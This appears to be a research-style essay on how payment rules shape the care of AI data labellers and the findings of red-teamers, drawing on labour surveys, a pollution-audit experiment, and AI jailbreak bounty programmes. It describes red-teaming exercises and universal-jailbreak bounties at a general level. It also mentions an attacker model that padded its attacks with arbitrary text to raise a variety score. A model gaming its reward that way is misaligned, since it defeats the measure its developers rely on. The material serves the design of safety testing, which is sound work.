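A labeller who expects to keep a job for years has more to lose by being careless than a freelancer on a two-week project, and more reason to learn the rules. In laboratory markets, long relationships have sustained quality that no contract could enforce. But employment doesn't guarantee that kind of relationship. Many employed data workers describe rushed reviews and unclear standards, and a client can end more than a thousand jobs at once by dropping a supplier. The strongest field evidence, from pollution auditors in India, suggests that outside contractors also do honest work if their fee covers the cost of the job and someone independent checks the results.

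### What changes apart from the pay formula

A job and a series of freelance tasks can pay the same hourly wage and still differ in ways that might affect care.

| | Secure job | Freelance tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected length | Months or years | Until the tasks run out |
| Losing the work | Notice and a reason | Suspension, perhaps without explanation |
| Learning the rules | On paid time | Often on unpaid time |
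| An unclear item | Ask a colleague or manager | Guess, skip it or ask in a chat group |
| A slow, hard item | Costs the employer money | Costs the worker money |

Few real contracts match either column exactly, so it is hard to learn much by comparing employees' labels with freelancers'. Employees might make fewer errors because their jobs are secure, or because they had more training, passed a harder entry test, earn more or live where people speak the chatbot's language. In the US union survey, contractors earned about as much per hour as full-time employees but far more than part-time ones, so the pay gap depends on which employees a researcher compares them with.

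Paid training is one of the main reasons to expect employees to do better than freelancers. A study that gave both groups the same training and wage could isolate the effect of security, but it would remove part of what a secure job offers. Testing which features of the job matter would be more useful, since a supplier could offer several of them to freelancers too.

### Quality that no contract can enforce

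No contract can make a labeller think hard about which of two answers is more misleading, because nobody could prove afterwards that the labeller hadn't. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, studied trades whose terms no third party could enforce. Most trades in their experiment began with private offers, and the two sides formed long-term relationships voluntarily and shared the gains equally. If one side made little effort or delivered poor quality, the other ended the relationship, which strongly affected behaviour. The successful long-term relationships combined generous pay with high effort.

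The generosity matters because losing a job is a punishment only if the job is better than the alternatives. A simple condition shows how this works. Suppose a week of careful work costs a labeller c in extra effort. If the labeller is careless, there is a probability p of losing the job. A careful labeller expects the job to last T more weeks, and each week is worth r more than the next-best option, after subtracting the cost of care. Being careful pays if

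p × T × r > c

Let c be $20, p 10% and r $15. If the labeller expects another 50 weeks of work, a careless week saves $20 but has an expected cost of $75, so it isn't worth it. If the project has only four weeks left, the expected cost is $6 and the labeller does better by being careless. To make care worthwhile then, the supplier would have to make the job worth over $50 a week more than the alternatives.

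The threat of losing a project may still motivate doctors and programmers who label data, even though they can often find other work. *Competition and Relational Contracts* (2004), a draft paper by the same three economists, tested a market in which employers wanted more workers than were available. Unwritten agreements still sustained substantial effort, and the competition for workers did not weaken these agreements. Employers who value good work can presumably pay enough that even workers with other offers want to keep the relationship.

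Under this condition, if a supplier never checks the work or never acts on what it finds, p is zero and a long contract gives the labeller no financial reason to be careful, though pride and concern for the result may still motivate care. The most useful promise is therefore that the job will last as long as the work is good.

Outsourcing firms often can't make that promise, because their clients can leave for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. The woman Arends interviewed at Sama said managers had linked Meta's departure to a Swedish newspaper's February report on intimate footage captured by Meta's smart glasses. She recalled that Meta emptied all the work queues around midnight on the day the report appeared. Neither company responded to Arends's request for comment. If her account is right, more careful labelling would not have saved anyone's job. She also could infer little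 about T from her ten years at Sama, because T depends on how long the work will continue.

Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers' Association, told Arends that people employed directly by Meta would be paid well and protected from harm. Direct employees would at least not risk losing their jobs because a developer dropped its supplier, although developers can also cut their own staff.

### When careful workers lose their accounts too

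The threat of removal encourages care only if careful workers are safer than careless ones. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. A former Outlier worker described being locked out for violating community guidelines and getting what looked like a template reply from support. Three months later, a manager the worker knew got them reinstated. The worker concluded that an automatic flag had caused the suspension and that nobody had looked into it.

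Mistakes like this can remove the incentive to be careful in the earlier example. Suppose the labeller with 50 weeks of expected work now faces a 5% risk each week of being removed by mistake, even when careful. The risk after a careless week is still 10%, so carelessness adds only five percentage points. The job is also worth less, because a careful worker who gets through the current week can expect about 14 more weeks instead of 50. The expected cost of a careless week falls from $75 to about $11, which is less than the $20 cost of care. A supplier that suspends people more readily to frighten them into being careful could therefore end up with less careful work.

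Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, told the union's researchers that the platform explains little about suspensions to stop scammers. A full explanation could indeed teach cheats how to avoid the checks. But a supplier could have a person review each suspension and tell the worker which rule was at issue, without describing how it detected the problem.

Workers also need to know what counts as good work. Only 14% of respondents said their employer had made completely clear what they had to do to stay in good standing, while 36% found the requirements very unclear. One worker said layoffs seemed random, regardless of the quality of someone's work. Without clear standards, workers may focus on whatever they know their employer is watching, which is often speed. One contractor called the target time "the almighty driver" and said nobody knew whether they were ahead of or behind their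 colleagues.

The survey's 160 respondents were not a random sample, and the union and advocacy group behind it both want better conditions for data workers. They interviewed 15 of the respondents but didn't examine anyone's labels. The survey is therefore evidence of what some workers experience, but only weak evidence of how those experiences affect the quality of their work. About four in five respondents were employees, which casts doubt on the idea that employment alone would solve these problems.

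### Who pays for learning the rules?

Many labellers read their instructions without pay. In the survey, 26% of respondents had unpaid training, and 53% were not paid for taking the tests that decide who gets a job. A rater in Ohio said that the employer suggested training instead of requiring it, to avoid paying for it. Unpaid training was far more common among contractors than full-time employees, although only about 30 contractors took part. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews with people who worked for Outlier and its competitors, also reports that training and meetings at Outlier are mostly unpaid.

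A longer job makes learning the rules worthwhile, even when the reading is unpaid. Suppose a harm policy takes two hours to read properly and a project pays $20 an hour. A freelancer who expects ten hours of paid work and reads the whole policy without pay earns $16.67 an hour overall. Skimming it in half an hour raises that to $19.05. Someone who expects 1,000 hours of paid work earns $19.96 an hour even after reading the whole policy.

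The supplier faces the same calculation. Paying for two hours of reading adds 20% to the wage bill for a ten-hour worker but only 0.2% for a 1,000-hour worker. Short contracts therefore give both sides a reason to neglect training. A supplier can change the worker's incentive by paying for the reading, preferably with a short test afterwards so that people don't just leave the document open.

Only 15% of data workers surveyed called their training highly effective, and 46% said that at least several times a week they had to do tasks they were not adequately trained for. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that didn't cover the range of answers raters saw every day. A fact-checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of poor or unusable work. That is one person's impression, but it suggests that workers can't prevent some poor work by taking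 more care.

Long service is also less valuable if the work keeps changing. Another GlobalLogic worker enjoyed her job and had become skilled at judging a chatbot's accuracy, tone and relevance. Then the company began giving her completely different tasks each day, which made little use of what she had learned.

### An experiment with clearer instructions

*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) tested how much instructions matter by asking 307 people on Prolific to judge whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for someone in a wheelchair. One group received detailed rules, which allowed a doorstep of up to 2 cm but required every ramp to have a handrail. A second group received the same kind of rules without those details. A third was told only that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without help.

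| Instructions | Accuracy | Said the instructions "helped a lot" |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | 85.6% | 56% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% | 40% |
| General standard | 74.9% | 43% |

Half the participants in each group could also earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. Accuracy was 80.1% with the bonus and 78.2% without it. The improvement was clear only among people with detailed rules, who reached 86.7%. (The paper gives £4.50 both as the hourly rate and as the payment for the whole task, which took under five minutes. The bonus was therefore either two-thirds of the base pay or more than eight times as much.)

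The accuracy figures overstate how much the rules improved people's judgement, because one of the researchers labelled the photographs according to those same rules. Someone using the general standard might reasonably have decided that a gentle ramp without a handrail was accessible, and the researchers would have counted that as an error. But labellers face the same problem when a client has a precise policy in mind and sends a vague one. This problem may also be why the bonus had no clear effect on the other two groups.

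Vague instructions can also make a bonus depend largely on luck. At each group's average accuracy, someone with detailed rules would have had about an 84% chance of getting at least eight of ten answers right, compared with about 52% for someone with the general standard, however conscientious they were.

People given the detailed rules took 15% longer per photograph than those given the general standard, but they made fewer errors, so the time per correct label was almost the same, at about 3.4 seconds. The bonus raised the time per correct label from about 3.2 to 3.9 seconds, and the researchers also had to pay for it. Laux and colleagues conclude that clear rules were the cheaper way to improve accuracy, leaving aside the one-off cost of writing them.

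In a later commentary, *Better pay, clearer guidance* (2025), the same researchers argue that AI developers have an economic incentive to invest in data workers' conditions. The experiment supports the case for clearer guidance, but it tested pay only through an accuracy bonus, so it doesn't show what a higher basic wage or a permanent contract would do. All the participants did a single short online task. Those who had annotated data before were only slightly more accurate than those who hadn't, a difference about a sixth the size of the effect of detailed rules. Experience might matter more for applying a long harm policy than for annotating photographs of doorways.

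### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Inspectors and auditors are like labellers in that the people who rely on their reports can't easily tell whether they did the work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $510) for an audit. Doing one properly would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

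The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories. About half stayed in the existing system. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the others, so a factory couldn't choose a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges also repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, at the same places and usually within a couple of weeks.

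In the first year, every auditor in the new scheme earned the same fee regardless of what the re-checks found. In the second year, the most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Auditors in the old system reported a suspicious number of readings just under the legal limit. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives the share of airborne particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

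| | Auditors' readings | Independent re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 73% | 19% |
| New scheme | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a factory was within the limit. The new scheme cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The factories' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants, so they seem to have noticed the change.

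The same audit firms reported more honestly at factories in the new scheme than at factories that had hired them directly. Nine firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second, and the results held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself. In the terms used for pay schemes, this was an effort effect rather than a selection effect, because the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors replacing worse ones.

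The experiment introduced the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A higher fee alone might not help if factories could still pay for a favourable report, nor might re-checks if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. Linking pay to accuracy in the second year seems to have brought a further improvement, though the evidence for this did not come from random assignment.

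The higher fee mostly covered the cost of doing the job. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more than under the old system, but the travel, sampling and laboratory work cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping the measurements. According to the companion report, many of the auditors with the best reputations had already cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they couldn't make a profit on accurate reports.

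Careful labellers could leave for the same reason if the paid time doesn't cover a proper reading. Those who stay can rush, work unpaid or avoid the slow items. In the union survey, more than 60% of respondents had skipped or passed on tasks because the allotted time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. Passing a hard item to someone with more time can be the careful choice. But if everyone has the same limit, the next person may have to rush it.

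The comparison with auditors is imperfect because they had a conflict of interest. The factory paying them wanted a low reading, whereas a developer usually wants accurate labels. A closer parallel may be a supplier that checks its own labels before delivery, since it has a reason to pass work it would otherwise have to redo. A developer could send a random 20% of the items to a second firm and pay both firms enough for someone to read each item properly.

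The Gujarat scheme did not give anyone a secure job either. The auditors were outside firms throughout, and the experiment lasted only two years. Their reports became more accurate because the terms of each audit changed. A developer could change the terms of freelance work in similar ways without hiring anyone permanently.

### The case for freelance work

Some people can do data work only because it is flexible. In the union survey, 34% of respondents had a disability. One contractor moved to online work after catching COVID three times at a job on a university campus. Others looked after relatives or needed to take breaks for their health. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a survey by Ter Hoeven's team of more than 5,000 platform workers in Europe. Many were highly educated but struggled to get ordinary jobs, often because they were migrants or caring for family members. A supplier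 that offered only fixed full-time shifts would lose some of these people, including some good workers.

Flexible hours can also make workers less careful when tasks are scarce. Pawloski described people leaving their computers on overnight and starting at 3 a.m. when a good job appeared. Someone working at that hour has only limited freedom to choose when to work and is probably tired. A supplier could keep hours flexible but let workers reserve tasks in advance, so they don't have to compete for them in the middle of the night.

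Being able to choose tasks may matter most for disturbing material. One worker, a former victims' advocate, volunteered for sensitive content because she knew how to deal with it. She may well judge a threatening message better than a colleague who is desperate to stop looking at it. Most respondents said they could opt out of sensitive content or move to another project, but 11% said that refusing to sign the consent form would cost them their job. A Telus worker feared that opting out would leave them with no work.

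A large pool of freelancers also gives a developer a wider range of views. Suppose 30% of the public would find a certain joke insulting. A team of ten people chosen at random has about a 15% chance of including no more than one of them, and the developer could then easily conclude that almost nobody minds. With 500 people, the measured share would usually fall within about four percentage points of 30%. The same ten employees couldn't solve this by labeling more jokes or working more carefully.

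A wider pool of labellers helps when the developer wants to know what people think. It helps much less when labellers apply a 40-page harm policy, because differences between them are then more likely to be mistakes. A developer that needs both kinds of work could keep a small, stable team for the policy and ask a large, changing group about matters of taste, such as jokes.

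## How do payment rules shape what red-teamers look for and report?

Labellers judge the items a supplier gives them, but red-teamers choose where to look. A payment rule can therefore change which failures red-teamers find as well as how hard they try. Paying for each attempt encourages near-copies of one attack, and paying for each success can make the problem worse. Paying for each new kind of failure avoids it, but then someone has to decide what counts as new. Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing these rules among AI red-teamers. The best evidence comes from software security, where Google received more reports of the most serious flaws after it raised its rewards for them.

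### A red team paid by the set

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the first large exercises, in which Anthropic recruited 324 American crowd workers to get a chatbot to say harmful things. Anthropic paid the 307 workers from Mechanical Turk $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and the 17 from Upwork, a freelance platform, $20 an hour. Mechanical Turk workers could finish at least two sets an hour, so they could earn $15 to $19 an hour, at or above California's minimum wage at the time.

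Workers wrote a short description of their plan before each attack and rated their own success from 0 to 4 afterwards. Anthropic asked them to be creative, but pay on Mechanical Turk depended only on finishing the set. A worker who finished four sets in an hour would have earned $30 to $38, whether or not Anthropic learned anything from the attacks.

The workers produced 38,961 attacks, and about 80% of these came from around 50 people, an average of more than 600 each. Some workers reused a template, changing only a word or two each time. Ganguli and colleagues linked this to the pay on Mechanical Turk, where people earn more by finishing more tasks per hour. The multitask model would predict the same. But the researchers didn't report how common the templates were or test another payment rule.

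When Anthropic's staff tested the models informally, they found kinds of successful attack that were missing from the workers' data. Pay may have contributed to this gap, but the staff also knew far more about the models.

Ganguli and colleagues included each worker's platform in their statistical model but did not report how the task-paid and hourly groups differed. The released data mark the platform, but even a large difference between the groups would be weak evidence about the effect of pay. The Upwork group was tiny, and its members had a closer relationship with the researchers, whom they could ask questions in a shared chat channel. Upwork may also attract different people. A few workers produced most of the attacks, so one person's habits could noticeably change a platform's average.

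The evidence that these workers felt a sense of mission is also limited. Ganguli and colleagues write that red-team members enjoyed the work and felt motivated by a mission to make AI less harmful. The survey in their appendix covers only 15 Upwork workers, who were reviewing other people's attacks for at least $20 an hour. It asked about ten feelings, but not about a sense of mission. The average rating for "inspired" was 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 4. One reviewer wrote that they loved being part of a team that trained the AI, but this tells us little about the Mechanical Turk workers who wrote most of the attacks.

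### What later exercises offered

Red-teaming exercises still differ widely in how they motivate people. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. They identified thirteen ways the instructions varied, including incentives. Payments to people ranged from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for experts. Some exercises paid more for better results, and some told participants that their work would help keep AI safe.

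Their appendix lists 12 of the 38 human exercises as offering money and two as offering something else, but doesn't classify the incentives in the rest. Public reports often leave out what organisers told participants, so outsiders can't reliably compare the results of different payment rules.

Feffer and colleagues also ran an experiment, but it couldn't test the effect of payment because the attackers were language models. They produced 45 versions from five sets of instructions written for people, including Anthropic's from 2022, and the models then generated 22,500 attacks. Naming a different area of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for attacking a different model.

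People may not respond to instructions as language models do, and the researchers call for studies with human participants. Still, the result is a good reason to keep instructions the same when comparing pay schemes.

### Paying for attempts, successes or new failures

To see how much the payment rule can matter, suppose a red-teamer can either reuse a template or try fresh attacks. The template yields 12 near-copies an hour, half of which succeed. Fresh probing yields two attempts an hour, a quarter of which succeed. Every fresh success reveals a new kind of failure, while the template keeps revealing the same one. The developer sets its rates so that fresh probing earns $30 an hour on average.

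| Payment rule | Fresh probing | Reusing the template |
|---|---|---|
| $15 per attempt | $30 an hour | $180 an hour |
| $60 per success | $30 an hour | $360 an hour |
| $60 per new kind of failure | $30 an hour | $60 once, then nothing |

When the developer pays per attempt, a worker earns six times as much using the template as probing afresh. Paying only for successes widens the gap to 12 times, because attempts with the template are also more likely to succeed. When the developer pays for new kinds of failure, the worker collects $60 after about ten minutes with the template and then has to look for a different kind of failure.

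A developer that set its rates by watching people use the template would create the same problem at lower cost. If using the template paid $30 an hour, fresh probing would pay $5 an hour under payment per attempt and $2.50 under payment per success, so few people would choose fresh probing for the money.

The results could also mislead the developer. In a 40-hour week, the template would produce 240 successes and one kind of failure. Fresh probing would produce about 20 successes and 20 kinds of failure, as long as there were that many left to find. Counting successes would make the less useful worker look 12 times as productive.

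However, paying for new failures makes earnings unpredictable. A careful worker who probes afresh makes four attempts in two hours and finds nothing 32% of the time. On the terms the former Outlier worker described, with no pay for a two-hour slot unless the AI "broke", that worker would earn nothing for those slots, while someone with the template would almost always earn the fee. If the model improved until only 2% of fresh attempts succeeded, the careful worker would go unpaid in 92% of slots.

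An hourly wage removes this risk, but it also removes the extra pay for finding a difficult failure. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that a red team of contractors and bounty participants may lack motivation, or may get bored and stop looking for new attacks. This matters particularly in red-teaming because a bored team reports few failures, which makes the model look safe.

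The developer could combine the two, for example by paying $20 an hour plus $20 for each new kind of failure. Fresh probing would still earn $30 an hour on average, but nobody would earn less than $20 an hour. Someone with the template would get one bonus and then have no financial reason to keep using it.

### Who decides what is new?

Workers who earn money for novelty have a reason to make old attacks look different. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar problem in training language models as attackers. The researchers rewarded an attacking model for variety and found that it could easily raise its score by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised long attacks. They also multiplied the separate rewards for success, variety and other goals instead of adding them, so that a high score on one goal couldn't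 make up for neglecting another.

A developer could use the same idea to pay people:

payment = $60 × success × novelty

Here success is 0 or 1, and a judge scores novelty from 0 to 1. A failed attempt earns nothing, however original it is, and so does a successful exact copy. But the judge has to score near-copies strictly. If each one scored 0.1, the template's six successes an hour would earn $36, still more than fresh probing. In this example, copying earns less than fresh probing only if the score is below about 0.08.

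Software companies have a more natural test of whether a report is new. Google treats two reports as duplicates if they involve the same underlying problem, which engineers can often trace to a particular piece of code. Developers can rarely trace a chatbot's failure so precisely. They could instead train the model to resist the first attack and check whether the second still works, but this would delay payment.

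Even the success of an attack can be hard to judge. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate each of 1,000 attacks. Agreement among the reviewers and the attackers, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. Among the reviewers alone, agreement on success or failure was 0.55.

Attackers reported success about 35% of the time. If reviewers also accepted 35% of attacks, a kappa of 0.55 would mean that a second reviewer rejected about 29% of the attacks the first had accepted. On a pay-per-success contract, a worker's income would depend heavily on who reviewed their attacks. Ganguli and colleagues also weren't sure that their workers had the expertise to tell whether an answer about weapons or drugs was dangerous. A worker paid for each success might, in good faith, submit a confident but wrong answer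 from the chatbot, and a non-expert reviewer might accept it.

### Prizes and bounties at AI developers

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed that AI developers try bounties for bias and safety problems, with rewards based on each problem's scale and severity, but warned them to avoid creating perverse incentives. In an early trial, OpenAI received more than 1,500 submissions about ChatGPT for a total of $20,000 in prizes, or about $13 a submission, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). The prizes were credit for using its models, not cash. OpenAI said the submissions seemed to include few problems that its own red-teamers had not already found, though it did learn which routes of attack were most common.

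Developers now ask for much more specific failures. Several programmes reward a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably gets a model past its safeguards whatever the question. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new one in an invitation-only programme covering dangers such as chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) each offered their largest reward to the first person to succeed. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned these contests into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward.

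| OpenAI programme | What earns the top reward | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, from August 2025 | First single prompt that gets answers to all ten test questions | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5, from April 2026 | First single prompt that gets answers to all five test questions | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, from July 2026 | A universal jailbreak | $50,000 |

A fixed list of questions makes success easier to judge and focuses red-teamers on general weaknesses. But paying only for methods that work on every question can hide useful information. Suppose a red-teamer has a method that works on each question with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. It would pass a ten-question test only about 11% of the time and a five-question test about 33% of the time. The developer would want to know about this method, but the red-teamer might keep refining it instead of reporting it.

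OpenAI says it may give smaller awards for partial successes at its discretion. For GPT-5, it also offered $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers using several prompts. A published amount like this encourages reporting more than a discretionary award does, because people know what they would be paid for unfinished work. A developer could go further and publish a payment for each question answered.

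Most contestants should expect to earn very little. To test new safeguards, Anthropic challenged people to jailbreak its model, and counted a jailbreak as successful only if it got answers to all ten forbidden questions. MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore* quotes Anthropic's estimate that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months, for a reward of up to $15,000. If one of them had won the full amount, it would have averaged less than $5 per hour of the group's work. People may still take part for the challenge or the reputation, but a developer can't assume they will keep searching as thoroughly as paid staff.

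Planting flaws is one way to keep red-teamers searching. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) suggests adding artificial bugs to software to give people more reason to look for real ones. If a week's search has a 1% chance of finding a real flaw that pays $25,000, it earns $250 on average. A planted flaw that pays $2,000, with a 20% chance of discovery, would add $400. Planted flaws have to resemble real ones, just as test questions for labellers have to resemble real tasks.

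Red-teamers also learn from the terms what to ignore. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety and abuse problems that don't count as security flaws. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the bounty excludes jailbreaks that produce only rude language or information that is easy to find online. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes a clause that allows case-by-case rewards for other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have a clear fix.

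These exclusions save OpenAI from paying for thousands of reports of insulting output. They also give people little reason to report a subtle bias that affects many users but has no simple fix. A developer that relies on bounties therefore needs another way to find these problems, such as paying contractors by the hour to look for them. Scoring rules can have a similar effect. Feffer and colleagues describe a competition in which entries scored zero if they used more than a certain number of messages, so contestants had no reason to look for failures that appear only in long conversations.

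### What happened when Google raised its rewards

Google's software bounty offers better evidence that money changes what people look for. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studied 957 flaws that 487 people reported between January 2023 and December 2024. In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 but left rewards for the lowest tier unchanged.

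People then reported three more flaws a month in the most sensitive systems. Reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.67 a month. The total number of flaws rose by about 37%, but a test for a jump at the time of the change couldn't confirm that the higher rewards caused this increase. The evidence for the top tier was stronger. Two other Google programmes with unchanged rewards saw no clear rise in any type of flaw, although the researchers can't rule out other causes.

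Part of the change came from existing participants, who reported more top-tier flaws than before, while the share of flaws in a middle tier fell. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Raising rewards therefore seems to have redirected experienced participants toward top-tier flaws and attracted a few skilled newcomers.

The improvement was expensive. Google's average reward for a high-severity flaw rose from about $2,292 to $7,558, and the number of these flaws rose from 9.9 to 15.3 a month, so its monthly spending on them rose from about $23,000 to $116,000. Even if the higher rewards caused the whole increase in reported flaws, each extra one cost about $17,000, because Google also paid more for the flaws it would have received anyway. That may still be less than a serious attack would cost.

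Wang and colleagues suggest that some participants search for flaws professionally while others come across them by chance. More money can change where the professionals search. The others mainly need a reward that covers the time it takes to write a report. AI developers probably face a similar mix, since some of the millions of people who use chatbots will stumble on a failure.

AI red-teamers may not respond as strongly. Google has run its programme for years, and its participants can build a career on skills that many companies pay for. People who find chatbot failures may have fewer places to sell their skills. The study also ended before a flood of worthless AI-generated reports in 2025 greatly increased the workload of bounty reviewers. When a chatbot can write a plausible report in seconds, payment for success encourages people to submit anything that might earn a reward. Anthropic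 limits this in its bounty for ordinary security flaws by paying only for reports with enough detail to reproduce the problem.

### Duplicates, delays and missing reports

Paying only the first person to report a failure discourages duplicate reports, but duplicates can be informative. If ten people independently find the same failure within a week, it is probably easy to find and needs an urgent fix. Nine of those people would earn nothing, and they may not bother to report the next failure they find. A small fixed payment for independent duplicates would encourage these reports, but friends could then share a finding and each claim the payment. The developer could limit the payment to reports that arrive before it announces the failure, and check for copied wording.

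The Google study can't show how common this problem is, because Wang and colleagues removed duplicates before counting the flaws. It also contains no evidence on findings that people withheld.

Rewards give people several reasons to delay a report. A worker who gets one payment per session might find two failures on Monday and save one for Tuesday. In a contest, people have a reason to report quickly in case somebody else reports first, but they may wait if they expect the reward to rise. Someone who found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in June 2026 could have claimed up to $25,000 then, or up to $50,000 by waiting until OpenAI raised the reward in July. Perhaps nobody outside OpenAI knew the rise was coming, but people who repeatedly see rewards go up could learn to hold back their findings. A developer could remove this reason to wait by promising to top up recent rewards whenever it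 raises the rate.

Red-teamers may also move to another programme before the harder flaws in the first have been found. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) examined public software bounties and estimated that a researcher's expected payoff from the kth flaw in a programme falls in proportion to 1/k^0.45. The tenth flaw would then be worth about 35% as much as the first, which gives researchers a reason to switch to a new programme. The study recommends raising the reward as more flaws are found. This conflicts slightly with the aim of prompt reporting, because people would again have a reason to delay their reports until the reward rose, unless each person's reward depended on how many flaws they had reported themselves.

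Developers can also change the terms after people have spent time on a search. SecurityWeek's *Artificial Intelligence* page reports that Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability submissions through its open-source programme. A long notice period would protect people who have already started searching.

Red-teamers also have a reason to stay silent because the developer usually both pays for a finding and decides whether it counts. An outside red team that wants another contract may hesitate to report an embarrassing failure, especially just before a launch. The pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly after several changes, including having a central fund pay them and choose their assignments. AI developers could similarly pay into a common fund that hires red-teamers and judges their findings. Some existing programmes aim more modestly to get people to report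 at all. Anthropic says its model-safety bounty is partly meant to encourage people to report already public jailbreaks through one legitimate channel.

### Distress and unpaid breaks

Red-teamers have to imagine harmful requests and read the answers, which can include violence, abuse and hatred. Ganguli and colleagues consulted professionals experienced in protecting content moderators, warned workers about the material, let attackers choose their own subjects, and let reviewers preview a conversation and skip it. They also encouraged workers to take breaks, go for a walk and alternate with less harmful tasks.

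The professionals recommended paying for time instead of setting a quota, because strict quotas can add to the stress of the material. Anthropic followed this advice for the reviewers but kept paying Mechanical Turk attackers by the set. The researchers don't mention paying anyone for breaks. At $8.50 a set and two sets an hour, a ten-minute break would have cost an attacker about $2.83. A reviewer earning $20 an hour would avoid a similar loss only if the paid time included the break.

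In the survey, the reviewers' average ratings were 0.31 out of 4 for "upset" and 0.24 for "afraid". That is encouraging, but the survey was optional and covered just 15 people with unusually good support. Anyone who found the work unbearable may have left or not replied. The survey also can't show how attackers on piece rates felt, or how people cope with the material after months of full-time work.

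A bonus for successful attacks could make workers less free to choose their topics. In the 2022 exercise, attacks succeeded more often on some topics than on others. With a success bonus, a worker who finds one of the more productive topics distressing would earn less by avoiding it. The developer could set a separate target for each topic, so that someone who avoids one can earn just as much from another.

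Using models as attackers still exposes people to disturbing material, because someone has to check the results. Feffer and colleagues report that their own review exposed them to accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm. A developer could pay these reviewers by the hour and include a ten-minute break in each paid hour. At a wage of $20 an hour, this would raise the cost of a full hour of reading to $24. Bounty hunters aren't paid by the hour, so they don't get paid breaks. A developer that invites them to search for disturbing failures could pay them a fixed fee for taking part, as well as the prize.

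## How could an AI developer test pay schemes on its own workers?

A developer or its supplier can assign pay schemes to labellers at random and compare how many harmful items each group misses. It already has the workers and the items, and can use most of the labels afterwards. With about 480 workers, a trial could detect a modest difference in care between hourly pay and a piece rate. It would probably miss the effect of describing a bonus as a loss unless that effect was fairly large.

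### Four groups

Suppose a supplier hires people for five weeks to sort 200 messages a week into harmful and safe. At 90 seconds a message, a week's work takes five hours. Each week's messages include 20 with known answers, ten harmful and ten safe, and a worker passes by getting at least 16 of them right.

| | Bonus described as a gain | Bonus described as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $20 an hour, plus $10 for each week you pass | $20 an hour and $10 a week, minus the $10 if you fail |
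| Piece rate | 50 cents a message, plus $10 for each week you pass | 50 cents a message and $10 a week, minus the $10 if you fail |

Both contracts pay $20 an hour at the expected pace. The supplier should check that pace in a pilot with workers on the piece rate, because the paid workers in Mao and colleagues' study were much faster than the volunteers whose speed was used to set their pay.

People who sign up early may differ from those who sign up late. Horton, Rand and Zeckhauser (2010), in *The Online Laboratory*, found that a task launched at 1 a.m. Pacific time draws mostly Asian workers for the first 12 hours, so they balanced their groups by arrival time. The supplier could do this by taking recruits four at a time in order of sign-up and randomly assigning one to each group.

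### Choosing the outcome in advance

Since plain accuracy would favour workers who mark everything safe, the developer could count each missed harmful message as ten errors and each false alarm as one. The worker in the earlier example, who caught 16 of 20 harmful items and wrongly flagged 30 safe ones, would then have 70 weighted errors (4 × 10 + 30). Marking all 1,000 items safe would give 200, and marking them all harmful would give 980. The weight of ten is a judgement about how bad a miss is, so the developer has to set it before anyone sees the results. Otherwise it could pick whichever weight favours the cheaper contract.

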